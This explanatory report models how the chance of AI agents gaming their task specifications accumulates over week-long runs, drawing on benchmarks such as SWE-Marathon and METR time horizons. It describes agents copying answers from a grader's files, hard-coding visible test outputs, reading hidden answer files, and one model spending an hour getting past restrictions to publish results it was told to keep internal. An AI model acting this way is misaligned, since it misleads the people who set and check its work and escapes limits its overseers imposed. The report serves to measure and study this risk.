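# How the Risk of Specification Gaming Grows Over Week-Long AI Agent Tasks

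## What counts as gaming and how the risk per task is calculated

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and that works through a task in a series of actions without a person directing each one. Specification gaming is when an agent satisfies the literal wording of its task by a shortcut that the person who set the task did not want. Researchers have mostly studied it in tests far shorter than a week, while companies let agents work for longer and longer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. Nobody has published a measurement, over many week-long runs, of how likely an agent is to take at least one such shortcut. Any estimate is therefore a projection from shorter runs, and it depends heavily on what counts as gaming and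 on the unit used to measure length.

### Gaming, error and rule-breaking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) gives the usual definition of gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who copies another student's homework to get a good mark.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a very similar case. An AI agent running OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log from a computer service for entries that matched a time window and certain error codes, then write their identifiers to a file. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls to read the log, filter it, remove duplicates and write the result. The agent instead listed the contents of the task folder and found an index file that the instructions never mentioned. The file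 belonged to the grading program and held the answers, which the agent copied into its output in two tool calls. The grader marked the task correct, while a separate monitor logged the run as an exploit. When Thaman blocked the agent's access to the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly.

It is debatable whether this case fits the 2020 definition, because the identifiers were correct and so, in a narrow sense, the agent achieved the intended outcome. But the task's author wanted the agent to search the log, and the copied file doesn't show that the agent can do that. We can cover this case by defining gaming slightly more widely, as meeting the literal or measured goal of a task in a way its author did not intend. A gaming event is one identifiable act of this kind.

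Gaming can go through three stages. An agent attempts a shortcut, includes it in the work it submits, and gets rewarded by the check. The log search went through all three, but other attempts stop earlier. Thaman's grader recomputes intermediate results and rejects forged ones. An agent that tries to crash the grader gets no reward, though Thaman still logs the attempt. The same agent can therefore have a much higher rate of attempted gaming than of rewarded gaming on the same tasks.

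Papers define "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats them as the same thing and sorts cases by whether the cause is a flawed scoring rule or an unguarded gap in the environment. Thaman uses "reward hacking" only for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes models that learn to exploit rewards during training from models that game their instructions once in use. Its examples of the latter include sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

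Honest errors and rule violations can resemble gaming, which makes the rate of gaming harder to measure. If the agent in the log search had misread the time window and submitted the wrong identifiers, it would have made an honest error, because its output would meet neither the letter of the task nor its purpose. If the instructions had said "do not open the grader's folder" and the agent had opened it, looked around, and then searched the log properly, it would have broken an explicit rule without gaming the task. If it had instead copied the answers from the folder, it would have both broken the rule and gamed the task.

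Published figures often mix these three kinds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts both exploiting bugs and using disallowed strategies as "cheating" in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) goes further and equates gaming with a failure in which an agent grading its own work mistakes activity for progress, which may only be an error in self-assessment. Thaman's exploit rate can include all three kinds. It counts skipped verification steps, which break a stated requirement, and because the classifier works from logs, it could also count an agent that simply forgot such a step. A manual check of 50 flagged runs also found three false positives, in which the agent had listed a folder but not used what it saw.

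Agents can fail often without gaming a task. In ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks, agents breached at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. In one task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. This is a serious failure, but it isn't gaming because the agent hasn't found a shortcut. Counting such cases would inflate a gaming rate many times over.

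### From one step to a whole run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final submission. A step is one action within it, usually a tool call and its result. Suppose that each step carries the same small chance p of a gaming event, and that what happens at one step has no bearing on the next. The agent gets through a single step cleanly with probability 1 − p. It gets through n steps cleanly with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

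chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of gaming at least once is about 1% over 100 steps and about 63% over 10,000 steps. If we also assume that an agent takes one step a minute, it would take 10,080 steps in a week.

| Steps in the run | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
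| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99% |

The middle column is n times p. For short runs, it nearly equals the chance of at least one event, so people tend to use the two interchangeably. The difference between them grows as runs lengthen. At 10,000 steps, runs average one event each, but 37% contain none and about 26% contain two or more.

The gap between the average number of gaming events per run and the chance that a run contains any gaming can be much larger if events cluster in the same runs. Suppose one of 100 long runs contains 100 gaming events and the other 99 contain none. The average is one event per run, but the chance that a randomly chosen run contains any gaming is 1%, not the 63% that the formula would have given. The average count alone therefore doesn't determine how many runs are affected.

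The formula also assumes that the risk never changes during a run. Statisticians relax this with the idea of a hazard: here, the chance of a first gaming event per unit of task length, given none so far. If the hazards at successive steps are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of a clean run is (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ). This product holds without any assumption of independence, because each hazard already takes the clean record up to that point into account. When the individual hazards are small, the product comes very close to e^(−H), where H is their sum. That sum is the cumulative hazard, and

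chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−H)

The chance of gaming at least once in a run therefore depends on the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the hazards at each step. A run of 10,000 steps with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 at each step has a cumulative hazard of 1. So does a run with 9,900 safe steps and 100 steps with a hazard of 1 in 100 each. The chance is about 63% in both runs, but someone who watched only the 9,900 safe steps in the second run would never see any gaming.

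Keeping the chance of any gaming to 1% over 10,000 steps requires an average hazard of about 1 in a million per step. A few hundred short test runs cannot establish a hazard that low.

### Steps, tokens and two kinds of hours

Researchers commonly measure task length in four ways, and a hazard per unit of one measure does not convert neatly into a hazard per unit of another.

Steps are easy to count in a log, but they vary widely in size. One step may read a short file, and the next may launch a program that runs overnight. Tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, track how much text the agent has processed, though a model that reasons at length uses far more of them for the same work. Agent time is how long the agent runs by the clock. Thaman stopped every run after 15 minutes, so a week of agent time would equal 672 such runs. Human time is how long a skilled person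 would need for the task, regardless of the agent's speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses human time to measure the company's own research tasks. It estimates that OpenAI's agents in October had a success rate of 46% on tasks worth two to four hours of human work and 35% on tasks worth four to eight.

"Week-long" can mean 168 hours of agent time or a task that would take a person a 40-hour working week. From here on, it means the first unless the text specifies otherwise. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mostly because they take fewer actions and write code faster. If an agent is five times faster, it finishes a 40-hour human task in eight hours, and in 168 hours it does 840 hours of human work, or 21 working weeks.

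If the hazard were one event per 1,000 hours of human time, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one event would be about 4% for the 40-hour task and about 57% for the 168-hour run. Two people who agree about the agent could therefore differ by a factor of fourteen in their estimates of the risk over "a week" if they define the week differently.

Both numbers also depend on the assumption that each hour of human time is equally risky, which there is some reason to doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the time tasks take humans with their difficulty for AI across 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. It rose much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time. These results concern success, not gaming, but they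 suggest that a constant hazard per human hour is more a convenient assumption than an empirical finding.

A week of agent time is not necessarily one long task. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

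### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle, the 50% time horizon, is also based on human time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR was motivated by the observation that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, according to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

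METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages their successful times (using a geometric mean). Where it lacks reliable times it falls back on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then gives each task to the agent in six independent runs, checks the runs for reward hacks, and scores each one. Finally it fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. One can write the curve as

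chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h the chance is one half, and h is the 50% time horizon.

A horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in a fraction of that time, or it might work for days and fail. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

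The figure also applies to only one kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Success half the time is a lenient standard for anyone worried about rare events. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

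METR's measurements have become hard to use at the top of the scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

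The main reason is a shortage of hard tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and few such tasks are left once it solves some of the hardest. METR (2026) reported when it released the suite that only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks.

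Those guesses affect the estimated horizons, but it is unclear whether they make them too high or too low. In a study of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in human times might lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

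Gaming makes the problem worse, because one cannot measure what an agent can do on the longest tasks without first deciding what counts as gaming. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures (its usual practice), 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

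METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the older suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour warning and the measurements above apply to the older suite.

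### Five views of a week-long run

There are five competing views of what a week of work does to the risk:

- Long runs make gaming almost certain, because even a tiny chance per step adds up over many thousands of steps.
- Gaming is concentrated in a minority of runs, so most week-long runs could stay clean even if the average number of events is high.
- Obstacles cause gaming, not hours: the risk depends on how often an agent reaches a point where honest progress is blocked, costly or impossible for it to check.
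- Agents are becoming more reliable per step faster than their tasks are lengthening, so the risk per run may fall even as runs grow.
- The worst event matters more than the number of events, since one damaging shortcut can outweigh hundreds of trivial ones.

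## The view that long runs make gaming almost certain

The case for near-certainty assumes only that the hazard never drops below some fixed positive level. That level can be tiny if the run is long enough, and the steps don't have to be independent. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that break safety rules, and the same reasoning works for gaming. If the hazard is at least p at every step until gaming first occurs, the chance of gaming within n steps is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n, the earlier formula for independent steps. With a p of 1 in 10,000, the chance of gaming over 10,000 steps is at least 63%.

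The hazard can stay above zero throughout a long run without making gaming almost certain, as Shen and colleagues point out. If the hazard is 1% at the first step and halves at every step after that, the hazards add up to only 2%, so the chance of gaming never exceeds 2% however long the agent works. Anyone who thinks that long runs make gaming almost certain therefore needs evidence that the hazard remains substantial deep into a run. The best-known argument that it does comes from research on how agents fail.

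### A half-life for failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried to explain why agents do worse on longer tasks in METR's data. He treats a task as a chain of subtasks. The agent has to get through every one of them, and each carries an independent chance of failure that depends only on how long a person would need for it. Success then decays exponentially with length, like a radioactive isotope:

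chance of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

This model gives the same chance of failure whether we describe an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. An agent that has worked for three hours without failing is also as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. Ord thought this would be surprising in a reasoning agent, and he took it as a hint that agents were bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

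The model also predicts how quickly the horizon shrinks as we demand more reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data, though he had not formally compared the model with other curves.

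He has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard probably falls as a task proceeds. That would weaken the case for compounding, but Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that constant hazards can produce the same curve if some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones. Among one-hour tasks, it completes about 2% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones. Among longer tasks, nearly all its successes are on easy ones, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within each task.

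Zhao separated the two explanations by looking at repeated runs of the same task. Passing a task twice is exactly as hard as passing one task twice as long if the hazard is constant, and harder if the hazard falls during the task. Zhao found that the statistics did not clearly favour a falling hazard for any model in METR's data, and that they favoured a rising one for the five leading models in METR's older data release. These results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and a rising hazard could simply mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. A constant hazard is still a reasonable starting assumption for failure.

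### From failing to gaming

Applying Ord's model to gaming takes some care, because in the model one failed subtask makes the whole task fail, whereas a gaming event need not end the run. A shortcut past a hard subtask may even be what allows the run to continue, so an agent can game several times in one run. The exponential formula still gives the chance of at least one gaming event, but it now describes how long a run goes before the first such event rather than how long the run lasts.

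Recovery also reduces failures more than it reduces attempts at gaming. An agent that breaks its program and then repairs it has not failed, so an agent that is good at repairs has a lower failure hazard. An attempted shortcut, however, stays in the log even if the agent deletes it a minute later. Gaming in the submitted work is closer to failure, because the agent can remove the shortcut before it submits. Compounding therefore applies most directly to attempts.

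We also can't infer an agent's gaming hazard from its failure hazard. We could define a gaming half-life as the task length at which half of all runs contain at least one gaming event, but Ord's argument doesn't link it to the 50% horizon. An agent could become twice as good at its work and game more often, less often or equally often.

Runs also end. An agent with a week available might finish on the second day, or tell its user that the task is impossible. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, worked out what this does to a related risk, that an agent acts outside its permitted scope. With constant hazards, the chance that the unwanted event ever happens is its share of all the ways a run can end:

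chance of the event, with no limit on length = e / (e + s + g)

where e is the hazard of the event, s that of finishing properly and g that of stopping safely. If the gaming hazard is 1 in 10,000 per step, and the agent finishes or stops with a chance of 9 in 10,000 per step, the chance of gaming never exceeds 10%, even with unlimited time. (These numbers are only an illustration.) A weekly figure near 100% therefore applies to runs that actually last a week, and not to every run that could have. Estimating the full process would require logs that record each kind of ending, and Bouke found that none of 102 published safety evaluations reported everything it needs.

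### A model that kept trying

The compounding view has some support from real use as well as from arithmetic. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. OpenAI concluded that the persistence that made the model useful also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

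In one case, the model published a result on a public website although it had been told to share it only inside the company. The task's own documentation asked for public submissions, so the model had conflicting instructions. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. Under the definitions used here, the first case is rule-breaking and the second is attempted gaming.

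Persistence alone can make an agent more likely to get past a restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 2% chance of working. An agent that gives up after one attempt would succeed 2% of the time, while an agent that makes 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time. Both agents could be equally skilled and equally willing to cut corners on any single attempt.

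OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected that the new safeguards mostly catch attempts and don't remove the tendency to make them. If he is right, monitoring would reduce how often gaming reaches the finished work, but the model would still attempt it about as often. OpenAI's post doesn't settle this, because it gives no count of runs or incidents. The post is good evidence that more time can mean more opportunities for gaming, but it doesn't show how fast the risk grows.

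### Gaming rates in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software benchmark from June 2026, is the best source of numbers on long runs. It gave agents 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler from scratch or building a working copy of the chat service Slack. By its own estimates, each project would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. The benchmark tested 13 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it act as an agent. Each configuration attempted every project five times, for 1,300 runs in total. Time limits ranged from 2 to 10 hours by project, and the agents did not know the limit. No configuration solved more than 30% of the tasks it attempted.

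In one run, an agent building the C compiler gave up on some of the required language features after about 500 steps and instead wrote code that printed the outputs needed to pass the visible tests.

To find cases like this, Desai and colleagues had a language model read each run's full log, submitted files and grader output, then give the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The score was based on what the agent's code and commands did, regardless of what the agent claimed about them. Honest engineering scored close to 0. A score of at least 0.3 counted as attempted gaming, meaning that the agent had taken some action that looked like an exploit, such as probing the grader or reading a file of solutions. A score of at least 0.85 counted as shipped gaming, meaning that the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the grader.

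Agents attempted gaming in 13.8% of runs and shipped it in 10.2%, though the grader rewarded none of the shipped shortcuts. That is 179 runs with an attempt, of which 132 ended with the shortcut in the submission. Rates differed enormously between models:

| Model | Runs | Attempted | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
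| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Among the models with 200 runs, shipped rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5. MiniMax M2.7's rate was 0%, but it had only 100 runs.

Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because their audit can catch gaming only if it leaves a trace in the log or triggers one of the grader's alarms. An agent that quietly tuned its program to the visible tests, or guessed that it was in a benchmark and adjusted its work, could be judged honest. The researchers did not measure how many such cases the judge missed. They also audited each run only once, and expect that a later audit that checks for newly discovered kinds of exploit could change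 the rates by several percentage points.

The judge could also produce false positives, particularly at the lower threshold. It could flag an agent that opened a solution file but didn't use it, much like the false positives in Thaman's test. The shipped rate is less prone to this error because it requires a bypass in the submitted work. The true rate of attempts is probably above 13.8%, but the audit doesn't establish this.

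### From six hours to a week

No run in SWE-Marathon lasted longer than 10 hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a newer set of 34 tasks, from September 2026, with a budget of 20 hours each. A week is more than eight times as long as that budget.

To project the 13.8% to a week, we have to assume how long the runs lasted. Take six hours, the middle of the range of time limits, and assume that the hazard is constant per hour of agent time. A six-hour run then stays clean with probability 0.862. A week contains 28 periods of six hours, so the chance of at least one attempt is

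1 − 0.862^28 ≈ 98%

On these assumptions, the gaming half-life is 28 hours, meaning that half of all week-long runs would contain an attempt by then. The chance of an attempt within a week doesn't depend much on the assumption that the shorter runs lasted six hours. It would be about 92% if they all lasted 10 hours and above 99.9% if they all lasted two. Using the shipped rate of 10.2% with six-hour runs gives about 95%.

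It depends far more on the model. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a more than 99.9% chance of shipping at least one shortcut in a week, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 13%. The 13% is very uncertain because it comes from a single case in 200 runs. The data are compatible with a true rate per run between about 0.01% and 2.8%, and so with a weekly chance from under 1% to more than 50%. Under these assumptions, gaming is almost certain for some models but not for all. The models are those of mid-2026, and the benchmark's public leaderboard has changed since a talk by Desai was recorded.

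Assuming a constant hazard could also be too optimistic. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a test in which agents play several text games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones. The test counts the whole sequence as hacked if any game contains a hack, on the grounds that hacking often emerges only after the agent has accumulated context. If long software projects follow the same pattern, the hazard would be higher in the 100th hour than in the first six, and the projection would understate the risk.

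### The choice of clock

The main objection is that the 13.8% figure already applies to week-long tasks. Every SWE-Marathon task would take an expert at least 40 hours, a full working week, and the longest would take ten weeks. If we measure length in human time, we don't need to multiply by 28. Ord's half-life is also in human time, so applying his model to the agent's running time switches units.

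Suppose instead that the hazard is constant per hour of human time. The chance of attempted gaming in a 40-hour task would then be 13.8% if all the tasks in the data were 40 hours long, and about 1.5% if they were all 400 hours long. The real mix lies between these, so the estimate from the same 1,300 runs is between 1.5% and 14% for a week of human work, compared with about 98% for a week of agent time.

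These figures are consistent because they cover very different amounts of work. The 13.8% is the chance that the agent attempts a shortcut in a single project, and the 98% is the chance that it attempts at least one across 28 projects, the number it would get through in 168 hours at six hours each. By the benchmark's estimates, those 28 projects would take an expert at least 1,120 hours, or 28 working weeks.

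Supporters of the compounding view can reasonably reply that the agents often did much less than 40 hours' worth of work, because they failed most of these tasks and sometimes ran out of time. If a typical run got through only a quarter of a 40-hour task, then 13.8% would be the risk for ten hours of human work, which would compound to about 45% over the full 40 hours. An agent that could finish such projects might therefore game more often than the agents in SWE-Marathon did, or less often if those agents gamed mainly because the work was too hard for them.

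The right way to measure a run's length depends on what creates an opportunity to game. We should count steps or agent time if every action is an opportunity, but human time is better if opportunities come with each new problem the agent has to solve. SWE-Marathon gives some reason to doubt that the amount of activity drives the risk. GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens per run with Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and only 0.4 million with a simpler open-source alternative. But in a sample of failed runs, gaming accounted for 24% of its failures with Codex and 57% with the alternative.

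Part of the reason may be that gaming saves effort. Runs with an attempted exploit used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs at the same task. A run can be short because the agent gamed it, which makes it hard to estimate a hazard per token or per hour from runs of different lengths. Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each, to learn how the failure hazard changes. The same experiment could show whether the risk of gaming depends on tokens used or hours elapsed.

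## The view that gaming is concentrated in a minority of runs

The 98% projection assumes that the risk of gaming is the same in every run and in every hour of a run. Someone who expects most week-long runs to stay clean has to drop at least one of those assumptions. The risk may fall as a run goes on, so that an agent with a clean first day is unlikely to game later. Or a few models and tasks may produce most of the gaming. Gaming may also come in bursts, because an agent that has taken one shortcut is more likely to take another. These explanations are easy to confuse because the same data often fit more than one of them, but they imply very different risks for a week-long run.

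### A hazard that falls with length

Ord gave up his constant half-life in February 2026 because of an analysis that Gus Hamilton had published 12 days earlier. Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard curve for survival times that has one more parameter than the exponential curve. One can write it as

chance of success on a task of length t = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k sets how the hazard changes with task length. The cumulative hazard is (t/s)^k. If k is 1, the cumulative hazard grows in proportion to t, which is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, each extra hour adds less than the hour before. With a k of 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the cumulative hazard by about 1.5 instead of 2. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a machine part that wears out.

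Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. Ord puts k at typically about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for humans, while Zhao gives Hamilton's range for the leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. The table shows the chance of success the formula gives for three workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
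| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k is therefore good for very long tasks and bad for very short ones. Ord didn't put much weight on the better fit, since an extra parameter always improves it. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He also noticed that k had hardly changed as models improved. Their progress came from changes in the time scale s, which lower the hazard at every length.

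Ord also warned that the Weibull and METR's logistic curve differ greatly for very short and very long tasks. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long, and it is unclear from the data which is right. Estimates for individual models are also noisy. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Instead, its fitted k was typical of an agent and its time scale was like a human's, which puzzled him.

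This evidence is about whether agents fail at tasks of different lengths, not whether they game them. It also doesn't show how the hazard changes within a run, because METR's data record only how each run ended. Zhao notes that reading k as a change within a run requires assuming that a task of a given length behaves like the opening part of a longer one. METR's data can't test this assumption because no task appears at two lengths. Differences between tasks can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. When Zhao fitted a Weibull curve to simulated tasks whose hazards were constant but differed from task to task, k came out at 0.53. An analyst might therefore find a value near 0.6 even if the hazard never fell during any task.

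We can still use the Weibull curve to see how much the weekly projection depends on a constant hazard. Take the 13.8% of SWE-Marathon runs with attempted gaming, assume again that they lasted six hours, and suppose that gaming follows a k of 0.6 in agent time. The cumulative hazard over six hours is then 0.149. A week is 28 times as long, and 28^0.6 is about 7.4, so

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − e^(−0.149 × 7.4) ≈ 67%

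With a constant hazard, the chance of an attempt within a week would be 98%, and half of all runs would contain one by 28 hours rather than about 78. The weekly chance would be 95% with a k of 0.9 and 40% with the human value of 0.37.

These numbers assume that gaming over agent time follows the same shape as task failure over human time, and there is no good reason to think it does. Even if it does, 67% is a majority of runs. For most week-long runs to be free of gaming, k would have to be below about 0.46, which is lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading models. A hazard that falls as much as has been found so far would weaken the case that gaming is nearly certain, but it would not make gaming rare.

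### Safe and risky models

Heterogeneity means that some runs are riskier than others from the start, for example because of the model or the task. It has better support than a falling hazard because models differed so much in SWE-Marathon, where GPT-5.5 shipped a shortcut in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

Suppose that a company gives half of its week-long runs to each of these models. Suppose also that the rates apply to six hours of work and that each model's hazard is constant. Then

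chance of at least one event = ½ × (1 − 0.74^28) + ½ × (1 − 0.995^28) ≈ 57%

Almost every GPT-5.5 run would contain a shipped shortcut, as would about 13% of the Claude Opus 4.7 runs. If the company had averaged the two rates first, it would have started from 13.25% per six hours and projected that 98% of runs would contain one. Averaging first always overestimates this share when the differences between models last for the whole run, because the riskier model's shortcuts often occur in runs that already contain one and so affect fewer additional runs than the average suggests.

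The same mixture also makes the hazard appear to fall. The next table shows the runs still clean at each point in the week.

| Time into the run | Share of clean runs that use GPT-5.5 | Chance of a first event in the next six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 13.3% |
| 1 day | 23% | 6.5% |
| 2 days | 9% | 2.7% |
| 3 days | 3% | 1.2% |
| 6 days | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Neither model becomes safer during the week. Runs of the riskier model drop out of the clean group until almost all the runs left in it are from Claude Opus 4.7. Someone who knew only the pooled share of affected runs at six hours and at one week would infer a k of about 0.53 and might conclude that agents become less likely to game after the first day or two. That conclusion would be dangerous for a company that used only GPT-5.5, because its runs would be just as likely to game on the third day as on the first.

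Using two models at opposite ends of the range may overstate the effect. If we repeat the calculation with all nine models in SWE-Marathon, in the proportions in which Desai and colleagues tested them, about 65% of week-long runs would contain a shipped shortcut, compared with 95% when we project from the pooled rate of 10.2%. Accounting for differences between the models therefore lowers the estimate considerably, but most runs would still contain gaming. Most would be free of it only if companies gave most of their long work to the safer models.

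The calculation also assumes that a safe run stays safe all week. That is plausible if the risk comes from the model, because a company will often use one model throughout. It is less plausible if the risk comes from the task. Suppose that half of all six-hour projects carry a 26% chance of gaming and half carry 0.5%, whichever model does them. If an agent spends the week on one kind of project, picked at random, its chance of gaming at least once is 57%, as before. But if it gets a new project at random every six hours, it soon meets some of the risky ones, and that chance goes back up to 98%.

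Tasks differ in how hard they are for agents. According to Zhao's account of Nguyen and Fithian's study of METR's tasks, 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one agent on one task ended in all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, roughly 60% would. These figures again measure success, not gaming.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* suggests that gaming depends more on the combination of model and opportunity than on either alone. It plants shortcuts in text games and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of the runs that allowed it, but opened a file containing the answer in only 10% of the runs that offered one. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answer file in 56% of runs and read the instructions in 26%. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file, but it exploited planted bugs in the games' code in 28% of runs. These rates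 are imprecise because they come from only five runs per game, but they suggest that a model that rarely takes one kind of shortcut may often take another, and a varied week of work would expose it to many kinds.

### When one shortcut leads to another

Contagion means that one gaming event makes another more likely in the same run. The best evidence for it comes from another experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, published in May 2026. Agents played Wordle, in which a player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. They could also look through a set of files, one of which held the secret word. The rules didn't mention this file, and looking through files didn't use up a turn. Software counted any reading of the file as a hack.

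Each run was ten games in a row, and the agent remembered all the earlier ones. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 runs each. The experiment excluded Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 because they never hacked in this set-up.

The agents often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file. After that they nearly always opened it again. They were much more likely to hack a game if they had already hacked one in the same run than they were overall, and the paper describes hacking as addictive.

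That comparison can't show whether one hack makes later hacks more likely or some runs are more prone to hacking from the start. Suppose half the runs hack in nine games out of ten and the other half never hack. The overall rate is 45% and the rate after an earlier hack is 90%, even though no hack has influenced any other. The second rate is higher because only runs from the first half ever have an earlier hack. Pooling three models that hack at different rates could create a similar pattern.

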